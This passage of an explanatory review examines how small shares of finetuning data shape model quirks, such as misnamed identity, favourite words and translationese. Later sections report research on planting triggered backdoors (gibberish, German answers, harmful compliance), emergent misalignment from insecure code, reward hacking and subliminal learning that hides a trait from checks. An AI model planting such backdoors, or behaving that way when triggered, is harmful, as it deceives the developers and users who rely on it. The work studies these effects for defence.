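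Web text might explain why Kimi calls itself Claude. A model guessing from the web would probably say "ChatGPT" at least as often as "Claude", but developers may specifically train their models not to say "I am ChatGPT", since that mistake is so well known, and "Claude" could be what is left. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* raises this objection to its own evidence. It also cites a study by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which Kimi K3 produced dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". This finding doesn't clearly point to distilled answers either, because real Claude models don't call themselves that, and such strings appear in developers' code and logs.

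Kimi K3 also didn't write like Claude. In scenarios that tempted the model to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers. Kimi did so in 11%, whether or not it was told it was Claude. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, went from 12% to 42% when told it was Claude, but it also began saying "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, which Sonnet did in 1%. GLM seems to have learned a distorted version of Claude's style. The phrases were picked by hand and the tests covered only a few scenarios, but the results are evidence against the idea that a model calling itself Claude has taken on Claude's whole persona.

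When Kimi misidentified itself, it consistently gave Claude's name across versions, so distillation probably contributed. A wrong name by itself is much weaker evidence. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used inconsistent answers about identity, obtained with adversarial prompts, as one of its measures of distillation, but this measure will also pick up whatever a model absorbed from web transcripts.

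A high rate of wrong names can still be proportionate to the training data, because the baseline counts only examples that ask the model who it is, and these may be very rare. Suppose a set of one million demonstrations contains 100 such questions, and 39 of the answers say "I'm Claude". A model that calls itself Claude 39% of the time when asked matches its data exactly, even though those 39 answers make up only about 0.004% of the set.

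### "Delve" and other favorite words

Overused words have left the clearest evidence outside the models, because people paste chatbot text into documents whose words researchers can count. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. In one study, Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 for words that had become more common than earlier years would predict. They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The estimate reflects how widely scientists used chatbots. It doesn't measure how often any model uses "delve", and it can't identify who wrote a given abstract.

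Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that were becoming more common in scientific abstracts and that GPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. They found several possible causes, which are hard to separate. The words might be common in the model's training text, even if they are rare in abstracts, in which case the model would be overusing them only by scientists' standards. Something in the network's design or the training algorithm might make them more likely. The model might associate them with requests for scientific writing. Or human raters might have preferred answers that contained them.

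The last of these has the most support. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gathered 32 such words from the research literature and found experimentally that human evaluators favored them. It concludes that learning from human feedback is at least partly responsible, but does not settle whether the evaluators favored these words because of their backgrounds or because of the rating task itself.

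That is evidence that preference training could raise the frequency of "delve". It doesn't rule out demonstrations as the source, since the people who wrote example answers may have liked the same words as the people who rated answers. No published experiment seems to separate the two. To do so, researchers could finetune one copy of a model on ordinary demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations with the favorite words replaced, then count those words in each copy's output before and after preference training. If "delve" were common before preference training in the first copy but not in the second, the demonstrations would be responsible.

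Constructions are harder to count than words. A sentence of the form "not X but Y" can draw a real distinction or merely add emphasis, and a program that matches the pattern will count both. Wu and colleagues propose that human annotators judge each use in context, and that researchers report separately how often a pattern appears and how often it is out of place. Few comparable measurements exist for the models available when they finished their review in October 2026. Users had complained of odd wording in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and some speculated that distillation was the cause.

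These case reports show that a quirk exists and that it spread, but they seldom show how much unusual training data caused it. OpenAI did not publish either of the rates needed to calculate an amplification ratio for the goblins. We would also need to know how many of Kimi's training answers contained "I'm Claude" and how often the people who wrote ChatGPT's demonstrations used "delve".

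## Translated training text and unnatural output

Translated text allows a more direct test than goblins or borrowed names do, because annotators can look for the same flaw in a model's training data and in its output. It is also common in training data. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues point out that lower-resource languages lack both datasets written by native speakers and models fluent enough to generate them. Developers usually machine-translate English demonstrations instead.

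### What translationese looks like

A translation can be correct and still sound foreign. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats a classic example from Martin Gellerstam, who introduced the term translationese in 1986. A translator may turn "a silly thing happened" into *en fånig sak hände*, which matches the English word for word, but a Swede would more naturally write *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). In one of the paper's own examples, a translation system turned the subtitle "Simone, your gift" into *Simone, din gåva*. *Gåva* means gift, but it is too formal for a casual moment, and the Swedish word *present* would fit better.

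Expert translators can measure translationese by marking every stretch of text that sounds unnatural, but this is slow and depends partly on taste. A faster way is to compute the text's perplexity under a language model trained on a lot of text in the target language. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 28 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 28 equally likely tokens. The calculation uses only the translation, not the source. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German phrase, *mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen*, that a model translated as "gain more quality of life". This translation had a perplexity of 620.5, compared with 27.6 for "improve the quality of life".

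Perplexity can also mislead. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, warns that translators tend to favor safe, conventional wording, which may be easier to predict than a lively native expression. The model doing the scoring may also have learned translationese itself. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann collected 600 subtitle lines that a translation system had rendered in unnatural Swedish, and paired each with a better version by a native speaker. They then compared the per-token probabilities that 16 fairly small models (at most 12 billion parameters) assigned to the two versions. The best model gave the human version the higher probability 58% of the time, and the worst 46%, so these models were close to chance on any single sentence. Averages over many texts are more informative, especially when human judges agree with them. Liu,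 Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, propose a graded measure based on likelihood ratios instead.

### Stiff references and stiff translations

Li and colleagues wanted to know why models trained on vast amounts of natural text still translate so literally. They collected 200 English documents (news, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and posts from the question site Quora) and 100 German ones (news and Quora posts). Five models translated the English documents into Chinese and the German ones into English. Two, ALMA-7B and ALMA-13B, specialize in translation, while Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are general chat models.

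Three expert translators, who did not know which model had produced which text, marked the unnatural spans. Sentence structure carried over from the source was the more common fault, with about 3,550 marked spans in the Chinese translations, compared with 1,690 for overly literal phrases. The translationese span ratio is the marked share of a document's length, averaged over the three annotators. Li and colleagues counted a document as significantly flawed if its ratio exceeded 0.2. By that standard, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones were significantly flawed. The share of flawed translations in Chinese ranged from 36.0% for ALMA-13B to 76.0% for Mistral-7B, while in English it hardly differed between models.

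GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each worked under three prompts. The first simply asked for a translation. The second also asked for fluent wording typical of the target language. The third made the same request about style, but asked the model to polish a translation it had already produced. These are the average span ratios:

| Model and prompt | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain request | 0.22 | 0.21 |
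| GPT-3.5, asked for natural style | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5, polishing its own translation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, plain request | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4, asked for natural style | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4, polishing its own translation | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Li and colleagues highlight that polishing cut GPT-4's share of flawed documents from 43% to 25%, whereas asking for natural style raised it from 50% to 53%. Judging by the averages in the table, the first result is for English to Chinese and the second for German to English. The contrast is weaker within each language pair, because asking for natural style helped GPT-4 somewhat in Chinese and polishing helped only a little in English.

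They interpret this to mean that the models can write naturally, but that finetuning has taught them to be literal when someone asks for a translation. The request to translate would then be a trigger, a feature of the prompt on which the behavior depends. The Swedish subtitles show a similar effect. The model that preferred the human version 58% of the time did so only 49% of the time when its prompt asked for a translation of the English line. But neither result shows that finetuning is the cause, because seeing the English would make a literal version easier to predict whatever the finetuning data had been like, and polishing gives a model a second attempt.

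The training data is better evidence. ALMA's finetuning set consists of reference translations from public benchmarks, and the expert translators annotated a sample of 500. In 40.4% of the English-Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German-English pairs, they marked more than a fifth of the reference as translationese.

Li and colleagues then took 31,621 pairs from the same source, held out a tenth, and finetuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on three versions of the rest, each with different references. The first version kept the original references, the second used references that GPT-4 had polished, and the third used translations that GPT-4 had written from scratch. The researchers included the third to check whether any improvement came merely from imitating GPT-4. The results for Llama follow, with perplexity measured on single-sentence tests. A rank of 1 means the translators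 found that model's output the most natural of the three.

| References used in training | Perplexity, English to Chinese | Perplexity, German to English | Average rank, English to Chinese | Average rank, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 103.3 | 84.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4's direct translations | 104.9 | 88.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

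GPT-4's involvement alone probably doesn't explain why the polished references lowered perplexity. Language models tend to assign low perplexity to model-written text, but GPT-4 also wrote the direct translations, and those didn't lower it. People also ranked the polished version higher. Perplexity followed the same pattern for Qwen, and polishing the references lowered it by an average of 7.6 in translations from English into Icelandic, Czech, German and Russian. Polishing did not reduce accuracy, as an automatic estimate of Llama's translation quality rose from 80.0 to 81.8 for English to Chinese. Polishing the training references also lowered perplexity more than having GPT-4 polish the finished model's translations.

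Li and colleagues also filtered the references, ranking them by perplexity and dropping the least natural ones before finetuning Llama. Dropping up to 40% made the translations more natural, and dropping 20% also improved their quality. Dropping much more made both worse. Perplexity is also the paper's main automatic measure of naturalness, so that measure somewhat favors the filter.

### A small set with a large dose

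The finetuning set was tiny next to the roughly 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1's pretraining, but 34% to 40% of its reference translations were flawed, and every prompt asked for a translation. A model that matched this data exactly would therefore produce flawed translations at the same rate. In Chinese, 36.0% of ALMA-13B's outputs were flawed, compared with 40.4% of the sampled references, an amplification of about 0.9. For German to English, the average across all the models was 51.1%, compared with 34.2% of the references, an amplification of about 1.5. That average includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data is secret. The units also differ, since the output figures count whole documents and the training figures count mostly single sentences. These ratios are rough, but they give little reason to think that the flawed references had disproportionate influence.

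The retraining doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-4 polished all the references, including the natural ones, so the experiment shows that a model's style follows its finetuning data, as the proportional baseline predicts. The surprise theory also predicts that each token of an unnatural reference will change the model more, at least early in training, because unnatural references have higher perplexity. To test that, researchers would have to compare models trained on different shares of flawed references.

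### Stiff wording, foreign content and broken tasks

Translated demonstrations can harm a model for reasons other than stiff wording. In an early comparison, *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) finetuned eight base models in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. Native speakers had written 3,854 demonstrations in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. Chen and colleagues also translated equal numbers of English demonstrations with Google Translate or Cohere's language model Command R.

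Models trained on native data usually scored a few points higher on exams and reading questions originally written in Russian or Chinese. On CMMLU, a Chinese exam, Qwen1.5-7B scored 72.3% after training on native data and about 68% after training on either translation. The gap was wider on XQuAD, which tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage. Qwen1.5-14B gave the exact answer 36.5% of the time with native data and 28.5% or 26.4% with translated data, depending on the translation. There was no consistent gap on school mathematics or on a translated multiple-choice exam.

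GPT-4-Turbo graded Gemma-7B's answers to open-ended questions. On questions translated from English, the model scored 216.5 out of 250 with native training, against 150.0 and 157.3 with translated training. On questions from native speakers, the scores were much closer, at 206.3, 204.5 and 198.2 respectively. This is puzzling because, if stiff wording in the answers had caused the lower scores, the grader should have penalized it on the native questions too.

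To separate the effects of wording and content, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese demonstrations into English and back, which keeps the local content but adds two rounds of translation artifacts. On CMMLU, this round-trip data beat data translated from English for all five models they tested. Qwen1.5-4B scored 65.3% with native data, about 64% with round-trip data and about 59.5% with data translated from English. Most of the drop in score therefore came from missing Chinese content, at least on an exam that tests knowledge. Results on the Russian reading questions were mixed.

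Chen and colleagues also tried two ways to close the gap. Training on eight languages at once closed it on CMMLU for Llama 2 and Gemma-7B, but not on XQuAD. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold closed it in more cases. At the lower rate, Qwen1.5-14B scored 33.4% on XQuAD with native data and 33.5% or 33.6% with translated data, although they describe the XQuAD gap as always large. The model probably learned little from any of the three training sets at that rate. On the Russian reading questions, the lower rate cut its score with native data from 34.4 to 24.8.

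Translation can also break the task itself. If the task is to correct a grammatical error, a translation system may fix the error and leave nothing to correct. A request for a word that rhymes with "cat" makes no sense once both words are in Finnish. Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EuroAlpaca*, used a language model to sort 51,760 English demonstrations by whether they would still work after translation. The model classified 54.0% as suitable for translation, 24.6% as having some part, such as program code, that should stay unchanged, and 21.4% as needing a new version of the task in the target language.

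They then finetuned four small models separately in each of 50 European languages and regional varieties, and tested them on instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. The untuned models followed 30.9% of these instructions on average. Training on directly translated demonstrations lowered this to 21.7%, while training on the repaired demonstrations raised it to 34.9%. On a separate test of open-ended answers, training on the direct translations brought the models' wording closer to the reference answers, so a developer who looked only at that test would have missed the decline in instruction following.

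This was another case where the potentially affected share of the data was large, at nearly half of the demonstrations. The model that repaired the tasks also corrected awkward and ungrammatical text, so the repairs were not the only change. Before that correction, a model trained on the repaired data scored 31.2%, about the same as with no finetuning. In an older dataset, Bactrian-X, only the prompts are translated, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers directly in the target language. In the 20 languages that the two datasets share, models trained on Bactrian-X slightly outscored those trained on EuroAlpaca, 40.1% to 38.5%. SFT teaches a model to imitate the answers, not the prompts, so it makes sense that translating the answers would do more harm.

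### Losing an ear for idiom

Kunz tested whether language models prefer idiomatic Swedish by comparing the probabilities they assign to paired sentences. One pair contrasts *Låt oss ta en titt*, a literal version of "let us take a look", with the more idiomatic *Kom så kollar vi* (roughly "come, let's check"). During pretraining, models learned to prefer idiomatic Swedish more slowly than they learned grammar. When Kunz finetuned them on machine-translated instructions, their preference for idiomatic sentences fell sharply and early, while their preference for grammatical ones declined only slightly.

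Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann report results for a version of Llama 3 that the research center AI Sweden had further pretrained on Scandinavian text. This model preferred the idiomatic sentence in 81% of the most reliable pairs, compared with 57% for the original Llama 3. Instruction tuning lowered its score to 59%, undoing nearly all of the gain from the Scandinavian text.

Translated data may not explain the whole drop. Google's Gemma 3 12B also fell on these pairs after instruction tuning, from 71% to 60%, so some of the loss could come from instruction tuning itself. The result also depends on the test. On the subtitle lines, AI Sweden's model fell only from 57% to 53%, and Gemma's preference for the human version rose from 55% to 58%.

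### An English accent

Models can sound foreign even when nobody has asked them to translate. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, asked six models to write descriptions of 3,722 Wikipedia subjects in English, Chinese and French. They compared the results with the Wikipedia articles, which people had written in each language. For vocabulary, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the human word frequencies *P* and the model's word frequencies *Q*:

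$$\text{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two sets of probabilities. The measure is zero when the frequencies match. Two random samples of human text still differ somewhat, so the useful number is how far a model exceeds that human level. The models exceeded it by 0.2 to 7.3 percentage points in English, 4.5 to 14.1 in French, and 7.4 to 15.1 in Chinese.

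The models' vocabulary was thus less natural outside English, but their grammar didn't show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues parsed sentences into trees and measured how much the distribution of trees differed from that of human writing. Llama 3.1 scored 16.8 in English, 10.3 in Chinese and 11.3 in French, compared with about 3 for human text in each language. Its sentence structure was furthest from human writing in English, so much of the difference must come from something other than English influence.

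Guo and colleagues suggest that translated training text is one cause of the accent, but they did not test this. A model could also pick up English habits without any translated text if its pretraining data is overwhelmingly English. Only 8% of Llama 3.1's training text was in other languages.

### The missing experiment

Translated pretraining text can leave traces in a model. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, pretrained small models entirely on English text that Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages. None predicted native English text as well as a model trained on native English. With a gigabyte of training text, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 on English web pages, while the best of the others, trained on translations from Swedish, had 21.0. (The native model had an advantage because its training text came from the same collection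 as the test pages.) Models trained on translations from languages with syntax similar to English tended to do better on a grammar test, with a correlation of 0.61. The models also learned a distinct "dialect" of translationese from each source language, and they predicted each other's training text better when the source languages were similar.

In those models, though, all of the finetuning data was translated. No published study seems to vary the translated share of a finetuning set step by step while keeping its size and content fixed, although researchers have done this for other quirks. Li and colleagues' filtering comes closest, but it also shrank the set. Even if every reference they dropped had been flawed, removing a fifth of the English-Chinese pairs would have lowered the flawed share only from about 40% to about 26%, which is still far from a small share.

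Round-trip translation would make the experiment fairly easy. Researchers could take several thousand native Swedish demonstrations, translate 1%, 5%, 20% or all of the answers into English and back, and finetune a model on each version. Native speakers would then mark unnatural spans in both the training answers and the models' output. The translated text would have a disproportionate effect if translating 5% of the answers made far more than an extra 5% of the output unnatural.

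## Experiments that vary the dose

When nothing in the prompt predicts a quirk, the proportional baseline is a straight line. Researchers have compared real models with this baseline in two ways. Some experiments keep the number of quirky examples fixed and add clean data, so the quirky share falls. Others keep the size of the training set fixed and replace clean examples with quirky ones, which changes the number and the share together, so the resulting curve can't show which one mattered. Most of these experiments plant an obvious flaw, such as a hidden command or bad advice, because it is easier to count than a subtle quirk like a stiff tone.

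### When the count matters more than the share

In data poisoning, an attacker slips bad examples into someone else's training data. The usual goal is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model.

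The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so a 22-fold difference in share had little effect on the attack.

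Those models learned the backdoor in pretraining, but Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in supervised finetuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer questions in German when a trigger followed the question, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the set included between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

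For the German backdoor, they fitted this curve, where β is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the set:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Each extra poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, so the exponent soon approaches zero and the success rate approaches 1. The size of the set makes little difference on this curve, where a set of 100,000 examples needs only about five more poisoned examples than a set of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the set of 1,000, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

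Every training question that contained the trigger had a German answer, so the proportional rate for such questions is 100% at every dose, just as the relevant rate for the mislabeled cats was 30% and not 3%. A model that answers them in German 80% of the time is below that rate, so it has not amplified the quirk. The clean examples never contain the trigger, so they do little to discourage German answers after it. But when a tic has no trigger, each clean answer to an ordinary prompt makes the tic less likely. These results are therefore not evidence that 250 answers opening with "Great question!" would have the same effect regardless of the size of the finetuning set.

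### Thresholds for broad misbehavior

Training a language model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave maliciously in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and several groups have measured how much bad data is needed to cause it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. They graded the resulting models' answers to 44 unrelated prompts, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the examples, while insecure code had to make up 75%.

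The model had started to change well before that. Wang and colleagues also tracked the internal feature linked to morally questionable characters, which they named the "toxic persona". It became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The threshold may partly reflect the test, because the grader counted only answers that were clearly malicious, illegal or unethical, and a model could shift toward such answers before giving any.

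In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also finetuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, in which 10% to 90% of the answers were wrong. For the finance models, the table gives the share of answers that a grader rated as evil when the questions were unrelated to finance. For the code models, it gives the share of poor or dangerous answers to coding questions.

| Wrong answers in training | Evil answers after obviously wrong financial advice | Evil answers after subtly wrong financial advice | Poor or dangerous code |
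|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 29% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 49% |

Before any finetuning, 4% of GPT-4o's code was poor or dangerous, and the share was about the same after training on data with 10% or 25% wrong answers. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that even 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance.

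The code column measures the flaw the model was trained on, in answers to the same kind of question, so the proportional baseline applies. At a dose of 50%, the amplification was only 0.2. One likely reason is that Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature zero, where a model that had learned to write bad code a quarter of the time might almost never write it. This can't be the full explanation, because we would still expect nearly all the code to be bad at a dose of 90%, and it wasn't. The grader may also have accepted some flawed code. Still, the paper's recommendation of at least 50% correct data could depend a lot on the temperature setting.

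Thresholds also depend on what the test prompts look like. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and they sampled at temperature 1. With the standard test questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Then they asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look a little like the coding tasks:

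| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, misaligned answers with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Models trained on as little as 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers under the coding prompt. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

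The cue probably explains why the curve for GPT-4o is nearly flat between 20% and 90%. In these mixtures, every coding task had insecure code as its answer, whatever share of the training set those tasks made up. If the model learns to misbehave when a prompt looks like a coding task, ordinary conversations do little to correct it. A developer who tested the model only on ordinary questions would conclude that diluting the insecure code had worked.

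### Small doses that developers want

Developers can also use small doses deliberately. By default, Apple's models answer in the language of the prompt. To let users write in one language and get an answer in another, Apple (2025) added a diverse set of mixed-language examples, equal to 0.4% of the multilingual data used for supervised fine-tuning. Apple sampled English and multilingual data in a ratio of 80 to 20, so if the 0.4% refers only to the multilingual portion, the mixed-language examples were about 0.08% of the total.

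Apple published no comparison with other doses, so it isn't clear whether 0.1% would have been enough, or whether any such examples were needed. It's plausible that a small set is enough, for the same reason as in the poisoning experiments. A request for an answer in another language works like a trigger, and examples without such a request don't teach the model to ignore it.

A small share of the training data can also prevent damage. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting During Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Béthune, Grangier and colleagues finetuned models of several sizes on text from specialist domains, training them to predict the next token rather than to answer prompts. Models finetuned this way tend to get worse at predicting the kind of text they saw in pretraining. Making pretraining text 1% of the finetuning mixture was enough to protect against this.

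The surprise theory may explain this. As the model gets worse at ordinary text, each ordinary token becomes more surprising and corrects the model more strongly, so a few of them can keep it from getting much worse. The specialist data also doesn't specifically train the model to be bad at ordinary text. A quirk is harder to dilute because the quirky examples do train the model to have it.

### Clean data that strengthens a quirk

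In the experiments so far, clean data mostly weakened a quirk or left it unchanged, but one result hints that it may sometimes strengthen one. When Dubiński and colleagues used the coding prompt and asked GPT-4o what it would wish for, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as that share rose further. The difference was too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

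*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes much stronger cases, in which quirky examples had little or no effect until the researchers added clean ones. The name is a joke about homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A typical request began "Hey, Michael here" and gave seven numbers, and the model answered with ten more. They kept only answers that were bare lists of integers, so the training answers contained no German, and a student model trained on them could pick up the German only through subliminal learning.

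They finetuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists and asked it everyday questions, such as "Tell me a short story". It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

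Longer training doesn't explain the change. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as in the largest mixture, the rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 lists from the German-instructed teacher and no clean ones, the rate stayed at or below 4.0% in every run. In a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7% as they added clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones.

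The effect also appeared with the training set fixed at 30,000 lists. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned lists, rose to 58.7% when poisoned lists made up 30% of the set, and fell to 0% when they made up all of it. The location and height of the peak are uncertain. In a second set of runs, the rate at 30% was only 36.7%, and the peak was at 35%. But the rise and fall appeared in both sets of runs, and with teachers that answered in Spanish and French. A developer who checked a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore miss its effect.

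### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual setting, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the same effect elsewhere. They returned to the archaic bird names that can make a model answer as if it were the 19th century. In each of 600 poisoned examples, a user named Michael asked for a bird, and the answer was a name from Audubon's *Birds of America* that is no longer in use. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael's questions on other subjects. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked and the answer was a name still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and reached 77.3% for Gemma.

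Those rates are probably too high. The researchers checked 220 answers from other Gemma runs that their grading model had counted, and only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. Most of the others contained only historical fragments. But the fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the rise seems real.

The effect was smaller in the reward-hacking experiment. Reward hacking means satisfying a grading rule without doing the task well. In one example, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and says they will grade it by its proportion of technical terms, and the answer is little more than a list of such terms. The poisoned examples came with a system prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script (a form of inoculation prompting). The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary system prompt.

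All the training sets had 970 examples. When every example was poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the grading prompt, compared with 4.3% before finetuning. When only 20% were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under the grading prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. The researchers reported each run at its worst point in training, which inflates the rates slightly. Even student models trained only on clean data reached 5.4% by this measure.

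The simplest case is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its training set included 500 poisoned images of digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and labeled "7". It also included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When tested on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of digits from 0 to 4 to the training set raised this rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

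The network almost always labeled new digits from 0 to 4 with the patch as 7, whether or not its training included the clean images. It had therefore learned the training examples in both cases, but the clean images changed what it learned from them. Without clean images, the network could label every digit from 0 to 4 as 7 and had little need to use the patch. The clean images ruled that out, so only the patch could explain the label, and the patch came to affect other digits too.

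### What the effect depends on

The quirky examples need a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

Clean data also works better the more it resembles the quirky data. This table compares types of clean data for Qwen3-8B. The share of poisoned examples was a third for the number lists, 4% for the first two types of bird data and 20% for reward hacking.

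| Experiment | Very similar clean data | Less similar | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 33.6% (number lists) | 10.4% or 28.4% (half number lists, half general instructions) | 0% (general instructions) |
| 19th-century persona | 60.1% (modern names of the same birds) | 39.8% (names of other birds) | At most 0.5% (general instructions) |
| Misalignment from reward hacking | 15.7% (similar tasks) | 9.7% (general instructions) | 6.0% (math problems) |

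The effect weakened in Gemma but did not disappear when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with random integers in the same format. Gemma reached rates of 38% to 46% with random integers, compared with 88% to 98% with lists that the original model had written. Qwen3-8B showed no consistent effect with random integers.

Models also need a minimum number of poisoned lists to learn the habit. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists. With 500, it answered Michael in German 18.0% of the time at the end of training. That rate rose to 70.0% with 1,500 poisoned lists, but only to 72.0% with 5,000. Gemma needed a few thousand. Without any clean data, Gemma began to learn the habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists, and with 200,000 it always answered Michael in German. Clean data therefore determined whether Gemma learned the habit only when there were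 between a few thousand and about 50,000 poisoned lists.

The minimum seems to depend on batch size, the number of examples that training averages over before each update. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, every run with a batch of 64 or fewer stayed at 0%. One of three runs learned something with a batch of 128, and all three did with 256, although one barely did. A batch of about 200 contains one poisoned list on average. Backdoors with visible answers don't seem to have this limit, since Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one example at a time and still succeeded with 50 to 90 poisoned examples out of 100,000. The trace of German in a list of numbers is presumably much fainter than an answer in German.

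Clean data had a more conventional effect on a stronger poison, examples of risky financial advice. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 of these examples without a trigger, and 19% to 25% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to 3% to 6%, about the same as before finetuning. They then gave the 1,500 examples a system prompt that called the model an evil assistant, and again added the 30,000 instructions. The rate was 3% to 5% without that prompt but 49% to 54% with it, so the trigger had protected the quirk from dilution. This wasn't homeopathic learning, though, because a few hundred of the examples could make the model misaligned on their own.

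Dilution also weakens subliminal learning when there is no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which generating 25% of the student's training data with a teacher that lacked the trait nearly stopped the trait from passing to the student.

### A regression model

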